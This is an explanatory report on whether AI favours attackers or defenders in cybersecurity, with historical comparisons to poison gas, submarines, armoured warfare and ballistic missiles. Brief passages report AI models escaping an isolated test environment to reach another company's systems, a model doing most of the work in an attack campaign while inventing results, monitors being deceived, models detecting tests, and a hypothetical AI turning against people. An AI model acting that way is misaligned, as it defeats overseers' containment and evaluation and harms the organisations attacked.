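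Assuming that the two sides search independently overstates the attacker's advantage if both use similar AI tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each side finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each still finds 50 in total, but the number that only the attacker finds drops from 25 to 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In an article for a wider audience, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they still saw reason for concern that the tools would help attackers first.

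Attackers may also need several flaws in a row. If a network has three independent layers and the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a usable flaw in each, the chance of getting through all three is 0.63³, or 25%. This is why organizations use more than one layer. Extra layers help less when one stolen password gets the attacker past several of them.

### What AI systems have done in attack

Government agencies now test AI models on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes results that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company. The newest ones completed more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 per full attempt, but no public model finished it.

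By July, some could. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and compared it with leading American models. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another measured whether a model could turn 41 real flaws in part of a web browser into working attacks.

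| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Most severe result on the 41 browser flaws | 0 | About 20 |

An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one takeover. At the £65 per attempt reported in March, all ten would cost £650.

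The simulated network had weak defenses, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The NCSC also found that current models are fairly easy to detect because they generate a lot of conspicuous activity on a network. Each failed attempt could warn a defender who was watching. The tests show that the cost of attack is falling quickly, but not how well attackers would do against a competent security team.

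Some evidence comes from real networks. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organizations in which its model had done an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic blamed a group working for the Chinese state. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's work because it sometimes invented results. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment the company had thought was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

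Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates, and that AI does not yet give attackers a way into organizations that have done the basics well. The Hugging Face case fits this argument less well, because the models found a previously unknown vulnerability. The case was a failure of containment, as Woodward and Rogoyski say, but it was also evidence of what the models could do.

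### What AI systems have done in defense

In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. An attacker who had found the same 54 flaws could still have used the 11 that weren't repaired, so repair can limit the defender even when both sides search equally well.

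Developers have begun to use such tools on their own software. In late 2024, Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before releasing the affected version. In July 2025, it found another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Defense benefits when defenders find the same flaws as attackers in this way.

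People still have to check vulnerability reports. Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on, and some now receive more reports than they can handle. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, fixed dozens of bugs in 2025 that a researcher had found with AI tools. In early 2026, they stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities because so many people were sending AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

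Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can say exactly how close defenders are to finding them all. But Anthropic reported in 2026 that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, even though experts had searched these programs for decades. If the experts had already found nearly everything, a better tool would have found very little. This suggests that defenders still have some way to go, though finding many flaws can also bring them closer.

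### Organizations that patch slowly

A patch protects only the computers that install it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, used that flaw to spread around the world on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. NotPetya used the same flaw on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw.

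The telecommunications company Verizon estimated in its 2024 study of data breaches that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. Large-scale attacks on such flaws typically appeared within five days. Attackers were already much faster than most of their targets before the most capable AI models existed.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that the scaling model describes only some defenders. Companies such as Google have large security teams and can quickly adopt new methods. But "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and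 19% had trained staff in security during the past year.

In the software example, if the attacker finds 90% of the 100 flaws and the defender repairs only 10%, the attacker has 81 flaws to use (90 × 0.9), nine times as many as when both sides reach 90%. An organization that repairs so few flaws may never reach the later stage in which growth helps defense.

Murphy and Stone think many of these organizations have made a reasonable bet until now, because skilled attackers were scarce and ignored most weak targets. A criminal who expects to make $2,000 from attacking a small company has no financial reason to do it if the attack takes $5,000 worth of skilled labor. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many organizations to spend more on security only after attacks have substantially damaged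 them. Some of the harm will fall on customers whose data is stolen, which gives organizations less reason to prevent it.

Lohn describes a better outcome that could follow if AI as capable as a human expert became widely available. A small company could then set up its defenses as well as a large one does now, and might even be harder to attack than the large one because it has fewer systems to protect. Small organizations also get some protection automatically when they use phones or online services that a large company maintains. But many have software of their own that no outside company will repair.

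The available survey evidence is weak. IBM found that breaches cost over $2 million less on average at organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security. These organizations were probably also richer and better run, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

Defenders can also lose access to their tools. In June 2026, the American government required Anthropic to obtain licenses before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality quickly enough, so it turned the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country whose defenders lose such access is in the same position as a trailing-edge organization.

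### Lohn's case against a single verdict

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors defense and nine that it favors offense, and considered how AI might affect each. He concluded that cyberspace has too many aspects for one answer to be useful. The table gives some of his examples.

| What AI changes | How it could help attackers | How it could help defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | More attempts at the same time | More chances to discover an attacker's tools |
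| Speed | Less preparation before a war or crisis | Faster patching, where delays are longest |
| Expertise | Knowledge of unusual industrial systems | Better protection for small organizations |
| Amount of software | More code to attack | Help in designing code that is provably secure |
| Monitoring | New ways to deceive the AI system that is watching | Constant attention to every alert |

More attacks lead to more intrusions if defenders keep stopping the same share of them. An organization that stops 99% of 1,000 attempts a year suffers ten intrusions. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000, the organization has to stop 99.9% of them to keep intrusions at ten.

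Lohn thought it more useful to ask which changes would move the balance toward defense, whatever its starting point. He called his judgments preliminary and did not try to weigh the 18 arguments against each other. A hospital deciding what to buy needs to know which of those arguments matter most for its own systems. Slayton's point that an analyst has to specify the attacker, the target and the goal applies here too.

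Defenders could respond faster by letting AI agents act without waiting for a person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC believes defenders have to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. The NCSC has published a plan called Cyber Shield, in which some agents look for weaknesses while others defend the system. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the current tools are unreliable and hard to build safely into systems that people depend on.

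An agent with permission to disconnect computers or erase their contents can stop an intruder within seconds. It can also do great damage by mistake, or because an attacker has deceived it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Lohn suggests that people can get some of the speed more safely by preparing settings for different levels of alert and letting the computer switch between them. A hospital could decide beforehand which machines the computer may disconnect, and require a person's approval for the ones that keep patients alive.

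## How long defenders have taken to catch up

Many organizations take about two months to repair a serious flaw in their software. That is slow for software, but defenders in military history have usually taken longer to catch up with new weapons. Italian engineers needed about thirty years to develop a defense against the guns that Charles VIII brought into Italy in 1494.

The response lag is the time defenders take to blunt a new means of attack. The natural start date is when an attacker first uses the weapon effectively on a large scale, and the end date is when losses fall or the attack stops being decisive.

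The start and end dates of a lag are both partly arbitrary. Germany began a submarine campaign against merchant ships in February 1915, but its most destructive campaign started in February 1917. Losses began to fall that summer, so the lag was either two and a half years or about six months, depending on which campaign is counted as the start. The end can be even harder to date. Losses may fall because the attacker has gone elsewhere, as the German bombers did in 1941, and an attack can stop being decisive while it is still killing many people.

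### Poison gas and masks

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from almost 6,000 cylinders along a six-kilometer front (Hughes 2015, *100 years on*). The French and Algerian troops opposite had no protection, and the survivors fled, leaving a gap several kilometers wide. The Germans had few reserves ready to advance through it. EBSCO's *Germany Uses Poison Gas Against Allied Troops* attributes their failure to exploit the gap to poor planning and to the Canadian troops who counterattacked.

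Within days, soldiers held wet cloths over their faces. Next they used cotton pads soaked in chemicals, and by summer the British had a chemically treated cloth hood that covered the whole head. The OPCW's *Gas Mask Development During WWI*, a timeline from the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, lists at least five British designs by the end of 1916. The first defense came quickly because chemists already knew how to neutralize chlorine and masks were cheap enough to give to every soldier. Most of the delay came from making and distributing the masks.

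According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, British troops at Ypres even received a new hood in time for the first German attack with the next gas, phosgene, in December 1915. But in July 1917, Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns skin. Masks protected only the eyes and lungs, and armies found no practical way to cover the rest of the body before the war ended.

Gas caused an estimated one million casualties in the war. Forces War Records reports that only about 3% of casualties died even before masks improved, which seems low for the unprotected men at Ypres. Cartwright concludes in *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* that gas was never strategically decisive, partly because of masks and the wind. The defenders' lag lasted two or three months if it ended when gas lost its best chance of breaking a front, but it lasted until the armistice if it ended only when casualties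 fell.

### Submarines and convoys

In February 1915, Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. According to 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016), a force of only thirty submarines sank about two ships a day early on. In May, one of them sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, including 128 Americans. American protests led Germany to restrict its submarines later that year and again in 1916. The submarines still sank or captured 1.3 million tons of shipping in 1915 and 2.2 million in 1916, according to the Naval Submarine League.

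Germany lifted the restrictions on 1 February 1917, when it had 105 submarines. Its naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons a month for six months would force Britain to surrender. Monthly losses of British, Allied and neutral ships rose from about 497,000 tons in February to 868,000 in April. On 26 April, Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, cabled that Britain had lost 55 ships in a week. He saw no immediate remedy except more patrol craft, which the navy did not have. On the same day, one of his admirals gave him a report recommending convoys (Rickard, 2007, *26 April 1917*).

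In a convoy, merchant ships sail as a group with warships to protect them. Suppose 100 ships sail separately, and a submarine has a 10% chance of finding each one and sinks half of those it finds. It sinks five ships on average. Now suppose the ships sail in five convoys of 20. A convoy is only a little easier to spot than a single ship, so the submarine still has about a 10% chance of finding each convoy and finds 0.5 convoys on average. If it sinks two ships from a convoy before the escorts drive it off, the average loss is one ship. The escorts also don't have to search the ocean for submarines, because submarines have to approach the convoy to attack it.

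The navy introduced convoys gradually from May 1917, and submarines still sank 509,000 tons in August. Losses from all causes fell from 2.2 million tons in the second quarter of 1917 to 1.3 million in the fourth, according to Admiralty figures in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Ship Losses by U-Boat Attacks*. By late October 1918, the navy had convoyed 75,722 merchant ships and lost 433 of them, or 0.6%, compared with an earlier loss rate of 10%, according to Papers Past's *The Submarine War*. Chemins de mémoire's *1917*, from a French government site, gives loss rates of 0.2% for convoyed ships and 7% for ships without escorts. These two sources count differently, but both indicate that convoyed ships were more than ten times safer.

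The Germans met their target, sinking an average of about 620,000 tons a month in the first six months of the campaign. Britain kept fighting because it could ration food, build ships and get American help, all of which the German naval staff had underestimated.

The navy could have started convoys sooner. It had used them in the Napoleonic Wars and had escorted troopships since 1914. From February 1917, it also escorted coal ships to France, because the French insisted. But shipowners disliked the delays, and the Admiralty thought it had too few escorts. Weapons and Warfare attributes this belief to incorrect statistics. The official count of about 5,000 arrivals and departures a week included small coastal vessels, and ocean-going ships accounted for fewer than 300.

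Another article on Weapons and Warfare argues that a real shortage of escorts was the main reason for the delay. American destroyers started to arrive in May. According to Jellicoe's later account, available from Project Gutenberg, shipyards had promised about twenty new escort trawlers for 1917 and delivered one. But losses fell before most of the new equipment arrived, which suggests that the shortage explains only part of the delay.

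Britain organized convoys soon after the Second World War began in 1939. According to figures in Gregory (1994), submarines sank an average of 40 ships a month in that war, compared with 95 in the First World War. But the ships were larger, so the monthly tonnage lost was about the same. German submarine crews had learned to attack convoys in groups and at night, and the Allies did not defeat these tactics until 1943.

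### Armored breakthroughs and defense in depth

In September 1939, German tanks and motorized infantry, supported by aircraft, broke through Polish lines faster than the Poles could form new ones. Germany defeated Poland in about five weeks and France in six the next year. In June 1941, German tanks advanced about 300 kilometers into the Soviet Union in the first week.

*Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943* (Glantz, 1986) explains why the Soviet defenses failed in 1941. The army's 1936 regulations devoted only about 20 of their 300 pages to defense, and Stalin's purges had removed many capable officers. Weakened divisions held fronts of 14 to 20 kilometers, with positions only three to five kilometers deep and about three guns and mortars per kilometer. German tanks drove through the gaps and cut commanders off from their troops.

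By July 1943, the Soviets had prepared a much better defense around Kursk, where Germany planned to cut off a large bulge in the front. A typical corps held positions 15 to 20 kilometers deep, with 18 to 30 guns and mortars per kilometer in its divisions' sectors. Infantry protected groups of antitank guns, which covered the most likely routes for tanks. The Soviets also laid at least 290,000 antitank mines and a similar number of antipersonnel mines, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Mines at Kursk I* (2018). In front of one division, mines destroyed or disabled 17 of the 40 tanks in the first assault.

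The Germans attacked on 5 July with about 2,700 tanks and assault guns. The depth of the defenses slowed them, as it had slowed attackers in the First World War, and Soviet engineers kept laying new mines in front of them. In the north, the Germans advanced at most 12 kilometers in a week. In the south, they broke through the forward defenses in two places but were too weak to defeat the Soviet reserves. Glantz considers this the first time the Soviets stopped a major German offensive in its early stages.

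This was nearly four years after the invasion of Poland and two years after the invasion of the Soviet Union. The Soviets lost about three million soldiers killed, captured or missing in 1941 alone. Defense in depth was an old idea, but they needed more guns, more mines and officers with more combat experience to use it well. From late 1942, their General Staff systematically studied recent battles and sent the lessons to units.

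The Soviets also outnumbered the Germans at Kursk and knew the attack was coming, so the battle doesn't show that a weaker or surprised defender could have done the same. Armored breakthroughs were still possible for a stronger attacker. In summer 1944, Soviet tanks broke through German lines in Belorussia and advanced hundreds of kilometers.

### Flying bombs and ballistic missiles

Germany began using two new long-range weapons against Britain in 1944. The first, the V-1, was a small pilotless aircraft. On the first night of heavy attacks, in June, the defenders brought down only 33 of the 244 launched, according to Alexander. But radar could track a V-1 and guns could hit it. In July, the British moved their guns to the coast, where they could fire without getting in the fighters' way. Hill's *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) reports that the share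 brought down rose from 42% in the first month to 59% in the next seven weeks. In March 1945, it was 73%.

On 7 September 1944, the chairman of the government committee on these weapons announced that the Battle of London was over, as *Lost In Space* recounts. The first V-2 hit London the next day. The V-2 was a ballistic missile, which burns its fuel soon after launch and then coasts and falls toward its target, and it arrived in less than five minutes. By 27 March 1945, 1,115 V-2s had come down in Britain or within sight of its shores, killing 2,724 people.

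Hill's staff could have given the public at most a minute or two of warning, and false alarms would have been common. General Sir Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, proposed filling the air in a rocket's path with shell fragments. Scientists estimated that 400 rounds would have at best a one in thirty chance of hitting a rocket, which works out to 12,000 rounds for each rocket destroyed. The Chiefs of Staff refused to allow a trial.

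The British also tried to attack the rockets before launch. But the Germans could fire them from a small slab of concrete, and experts examined nearly 100,000 photographs of western Holland without finding a firing point. Hill concluded that the rockets' inaccuracy and small numbers had limited the damage more than his defenses had. The attacks ended as the Allied armies advanced.

No army tried to shoot down a ballistic missile in combat until the Gulf War of 1991. The American army first claimed that its Patriot missiles had stopped most of the Iraqi missiles they engaged, but independent analysts later argued that the Patriots had destroyed few or none. Defenses have improved since then. In June 2025, Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, which reported stopping about 86% of those it tried to intercept. Those that got through killed around 30 people. Stopping 86% would be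 far from enough against a large nuclear arsenal, so the defense is still only partial more than eighty years after the first ballistic missile attacks.

### Missing technology and unused answers

The table compares these lags with several others. COVID-19 was a natural outbreak, but it shows how quickly medicine can respond.

| Means of attack | Effective use | Response | Lag | Main cause of the delay |
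|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy siege guns | 1430s; in Italy, 1494 | Bastioned fortresses, 1520s | About 90 years; in Italy, 30 | No suitable design |
| Chlorine gas | April 1915 | Treated masks and hoods, summer 1915 | 2–3 months | Manufacturing |
| Submarines | February 1915 or February 1917 | Convoys, summer 1917 | 2.5 years or 6 months | Reluctance; few escorts |
| Daylight bombing of cities | 1917 | Radar and directed fighters, 1940 | 23 years | Missing technology |
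| Armored breakthroughs | September 1939 | Defense in depth, July 1943 | Nearly 4 years | Doctrine, training and equipment |
| V-1 flying bombs | June 1944 | Repositioned guns, August 1944 | About 2 months | Poor placement of guns |
| Ballistic missiles | September 1944 | Partial interception | More than 80 years so far | Missing technology |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | Vaccines, December 2020 to November 2021 | 11–22 months | Testing, then distribution |
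| WannaCry | May 2017 | Patch, March 2017 | None, but many users had not installed it | Slow installation |

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether defenders could have responded earlier with the equipment they had. No country could have built Britain's 1940 air defenses in 1932, because nobody had a working radar system. But Britain could have formed convoys at the start of 1917, and WannaCry's victims could have installed the patch. Soviet defenders in 1941 lacked some of the equipment they needed and also failed to make full use of what they had.

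Research does little to shorten a lag when an effective defense already exists but isn't being used. Better torpedoes or mines would not have corrected the Admiralty's count of ships. French pressure and the success of the coal convoys did more to persuade it to adopt convoys. If convoys caused the whole fall in shipping losses between the second and fourth quarters of 1917, each month of delay led to the loss of about 320,000 tons of shipping.

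### Does defense always catch up?

The table overstates how often defenders find an answer and understates how long they typically take, because it leaves out defenders who were conquered first. Most of the contests in it are famous because they lasted long enough for someone to find an answer. Histories usually treat a quick conquest as a country's defeat rather than as a case where the defender never caught up. The Ndebele never found a reliable defense against an invader with Maxim guns, and Poland fell before it could find one against German tanks.

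Some attacks ended or became rarer for reasons other than defense. American diplomacy led Germany to limit its submarine attacks in 1915 and 1916. The threat of retaliation has probably done more than interceptors to prevent nuclear attacks, and it may explain why armies in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Anarchist bombings declined in Italy after changes in policing, labor policy and publicity. These responses saved lives, but they depended on the attackers' choices, and Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917.

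Attackers face delays too. Germany had 30 submarines available in early 1915, 52 a year later and 105 by February 1917, so Britain had two years to prepare for the main campaign. Allied bombing delayed the V-2 by about two months, according to NZETC, a New Zealand archive. On the Western Front, attackers took more than three years to find a way through the trenches. A defender can use this time if it notices the weapon early, but Britain largely wasted the time it had before 1917.

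### What a lag costs

The harm done during a lag depends on more than its length:

harm = attacks per year × damage per attack × years

The V-2 campaign lasted 200 days, or about 0.55 years. The rockets arrived at a rate of about 2,035 a year and killed an average of 2.4 people each, for a total of roughly 2,700 deaths. Five years at the same rate would have killed about 25,000. If the rate of attacks or the damage from each one changes over time, the harm has to be calculated separately for each period and then added up. Britain suffered fairly little from its 23-year lag in defending against daylight bombers because it was at peace for most of that time.

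Many small attacks can kill as many people as a few very large ones, but small attacks give defenders more chances to learn. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year and each kills ten people. If defenders take four years to catch up, 4,000 people die, but the defenders can study 400 attacks. Now suppose there is instead a 10% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected death toll over four years is 400,000, yet there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that no attack happens. The defenders might then conclude that the danger was exaggerated, and they would have learned little about how to stop an attack.

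A long lag is tolerable only if the defender can survive the first attacks. The Soviet Union could learn from its defeats in 1941 because it still had enough land, people and factories to keep fighting. Poland and France had already fallen by the time defenders learned how to stop German tanks.

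## What the record implies for claims about AI

People who disagree about AI can all find support in this history. Some expect defenders to adapt, as they often have. Others expect AI to help attackers more, at least in biology and against power grids and water systems. Some think governments can give defenders the advantage by developing defensive technology first, and others deny that a technology favors either side.

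### Tabarrok's case for a stable balance

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that even technological revolutions have had little effect on the balance. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per person worldwide from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. (Armies in 1640 also had muskets and heavy guns, but the contrast is still large.)

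He made similar points about computers and biology. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, but hackers did not take over the internet. Reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. So anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

His evidence on computers is thin. He cites only the American military's cybersecurity budget, which grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, and gives no count of cyberattacks or the losses they cause. The budget grew slightly faster than the economy, and he thinks the growing share of business done online explains the difference. But this figure covers only one defender's spending and leaves out how much attackers had to spend to succeed.

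Tabarrok suggested that the balance is stable because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. He has since added a second reason, that defenders adjust their spending. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any defense that works and costs less than the ships it protects. The new weapon therefore costs the defender at most the value of the target, and more valuable targets justify more expensive defenses.

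This works if an effective defense exists and the defender buys it in time. Britain would have paid a great deal to stop the V-2, but it had no effective way to do so. Whoever pays for the defense also has to be the one who benefits. If an attack would cost a company $1 million and its customers $9 million, the company has no financial reason to spend $2 million to prevent it, even though society would gain.

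### O'Keefe's reply

The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The term usually refers to the balance between two particular states over a particular territory, while the graph covers the whole world. The link between the balance and deaths is also unclear, because easier conquest may cause more wars, but a strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War.

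Tabarrok's point about investment explains how deaths could stay level while the balance moved. Suppose, for example, that a new weapon halves the cost of breaking through, and the defender doubles its spending to bring that cost back to where it was. If nobody attacks before or after the change, the graph shows no deaths in either period. But the defender now pays twice as much to be equally safe, so the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's has halved.

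O'Keefe suggested measuring territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas he is almost certain that the four largest political groups of 100,000 years ago controlled less than 1%. Territory is a crude measure too, because states also grow through settlement and agreement.

His other arguments matter more for AI. A temporary advantage can be enough for conquest, and the conquered people gain nothing if their conqueror later has to defend itself. The worst conflicts have also become deadlier. By his reading of the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several did in each century afterward.

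One reader objected that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population. In a country with 1% of the world's people, that loss adds 45 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. The same death rate across half the world would add 2,250. Larger wars may therefore explain some of the increase that O'Keefe attributed to more destructive weapons. Under either explanation, the worst outcome has become worse while the average has hardly changed.

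Another reader of Tabarrok's article pointed out that the graph also can't include a full-scale nuclear war. Only a few governments have been able to build the most destructive weapons that physicists have proposed, so their restraint is evidence from a very small sample. The evidence from biology has the same weakness. If cheap sequencing had created a 2% risk of a catastrophic attack each year, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in twenty years.

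### The case that AI helps attackers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI often favors offense. In biology, they expect cures to take longer to develop than new pathogens, and a self-replicating disease does more damage the longer people wait for a cure. They also note that many viruses still have no cure.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that infrastructure is especially exposed because power and water systems may run unpatched software for years or even decades. Some systems can't stop for an update, some depend on old programs, and some use software from companies that no longer exist. They also argue that an attacker could make internet-connected thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is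 much less exposed.

One proposed rule is that dual-use technology should spread freely if it favors defense, but not if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. Applying this rule requires a reliable way to tell which side a technology favors, and delegates to the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva could not find one for tanks. The rule is easier to apply to a narrow capability, such as designing a more contagious virus, than to a general AI model that can also write software and translate letters.

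Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) reach a more mixed conclusion in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They call AI largely neutral in itself and say that the same system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. But they think offensive uses are often easier to develop. Someone making a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) needs only a tool and a target, while people trying to detect deepfakes must cooperate across many platforms and keep up with new methods.

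Corsi and colleagues list six factors that affect the balance between attack and defense, including who can use a system, how easily people can modify it, and how strong the laws are. They leave measuring these factors to future research, so their paper is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence that attackers have the advantage.

### Developing the defense first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for "defensive acceleration". He wants researchers and investors to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related proposal two decades earlier, to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

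Some of these defenses, such as clean air, don't depend on guessing which disease an attacker will choose. The approach also doesn't require a government to decide who may use powerful AI, which matters to Buterin because he worries about concentrated power as well as attacks.

Radar is the best historical example of this approach, because Britain began developing it four years before the Second World War. The delay in adopting convoys shows a limit of the approach, since a defense helps only if someone uses it. Buterin does not rely on defense alone. In 2025 he also discussed an emergency mechanism for temporarily reducing the computing power available for AI.

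### The view that technologies have no balance of their own

A more basic objection is that the cost ratio depends on the attacker, the defender and the attacker's goal. Country A might have to spend three times what Country B spends on defense to seize half of B's territory, while B could seize half of A's for a sixth of what A spends on defense, so no single ratio covers both cases. The ratio can also change if the attacker wants all of the territory or only wants to destroy a dam.

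Protecting a country against one enemy can expose it to another. Suppose country A builds a wall that stops country B's army and nearly all other movement across A's borders. A third country, C, has a contagious biological weapon that it has never used because the disease would spread from A back to C. The wall makes that less likely, so C has less to fear from using the weapon. On this view, alliances and negotiation may do more for A's safety than walls.

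Much of the history supports this objection. The Maxim gun helped invaders in Africa but stopped them in France, and Slayton and Lohn both rejected the idea that cyberspace as a whole favors either attack or defense. Still, some effects of a technology are predictable. A cheap air filter makes almost any airborne disease harder to spread, whoever the attacker is. The objection is also weaker for a lone attacker or a small cult, because we don't need to consider how the rest of society would attack them with a disease in return. It is strongest for rival governments, since each may be the attacker.

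### Can earlier contests predict this one?

History doesn't show a clear pattern that can be extrapolated to AI. Defenders found responses to siege guns, gas, submarines and tanks, but the lags ranged from about two months to more than eighty years. The familiar cases also overrepresent defenders who survived long enough to find a response. For most of the years from 1495 to 1945, historians disagree about whether attack or defense had the advantage.

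Early judgments about whether new weapons favored attack or defense were often wrong, in both directions. Leaders in 1914 overrated attack, bombing forecasts in the 1930s exaggerated deaths, and observers in 1973 declared the tank obsolete too soon. These errors are a reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will favor either attack or defense.

The word "balance" also has to mean the same thing in both cases, and here the analogy is weak. Most of the record is about conquest, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible does not need to hold territory afterward. In a comment on Tabarrok's article, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that a person who releases a disease to destroy the world is not also a defender, so Tabarrok's main reason for expecting stability does not apply.

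O'Keefe extended the point to an AI system that turned against people. Such a system might use poison or disease, which would not harm it, and it could keep its methods secret or build weapons that people can't operate. Human attackers usually expect their enemies to copy a new weapon, so they have a reason to develop a defense against their own invention.

The number of attackers also matters more in preventing mass harm than in defending a border. If 100 groups try and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 1,000, that chance becomes 63%. To bring it back to 10%, defenders would have to make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. An army at a border seldom faces this problem because it has only a few possible enemies.

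### Whether the old remedies would work again

Even without a general pattern, the things that helped defenders before might help them against AI-assisted attacks. Each worked only under certain conditions.

| What helped before | What it needs | AI-assisted biological attack | AI-assisted cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | An identifiable attacker with something to lose | Plausible against governments, weak against small groups | Plausible against governments, weak against many criminals |
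| Dispersion | Targets that can separate and still function | Only for a time, at great cost | Possible, but many organizations share software |
| Warning | Early detection and a response ready to use | Possible, but responses are often missing | Possible where someone is watching |
| Repair | A remedy that reaches most targets and limits the harm | Slow, and too late for the dead | Fast for maintained software, slow for old systems |
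| Time to respond | Survivable first attacks and a short enough lag | Doubtful in the worst cases | Likely in most cases so far |

Retaliation for a biological attack could threaten a government's cities and its survival, and a contagious disease could also spread to its own people. A small group may not care about either risk. Retaliation also requires identifying the attacker, which can take too long. The FBI needed nearly seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters. Investigators have traced many cyberattacks faster, but criminals often live in countries that won't arrest them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make attacks harder to trace.

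*Superintelligence Strategy* reflects these limits in its proposals. It argues that rival governments can deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that threats probably won't be enough to stop terrorists, so it proposes keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI systems out of their reach.

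Soldiers could spread out under fire and still fight. People can also stay apart during an epidemic, but a society can't do this indefinitely, because hospitals, food and electricity depend on workers who have to meet.

Computer systems can also be dispersed, in the sense that they don't all depend on the same program. Suppose 100 hospitals use one program that has a 1% chance of failing in an attack. On average one hospital fails, but either none fail or all 100 do. If the hospitals instead use ten unrelated programs, each with the same 1% risk, the average is still one. The chance that some hospitals fail rises to about 10%, but the chance that all of them fail almost disappears. Most companies have moved toward sharing software, for good reasons that include lower costs and faster patches. This means their systems can fail together, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5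 million computers in 2024.

Early warning helps defenders who are ready to act on it. Radar was valuable in 1940 because fighters were waiting to take off. Testing sewage or patients' samples for unusual genetic sequences could reveal an outbreak early, but health officials would then need stockpiled masks, tests or treatments. A network's owner can detect an intruder, but a person or program must be watching and have permission to act.

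Tests of new AI models can provide another kind of warning months before any attack, by showing what attackers may be able to do once similar models become freely available. This warning is useful only if the tests find the dangerous ability, but Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

**Repair.** A software patch can reach millions of computers in a day, but it doesn't reach old systems that nobody updates, and it can't fix an electrical transformer that has already burned out. Biological defenses can't be updated overnight.

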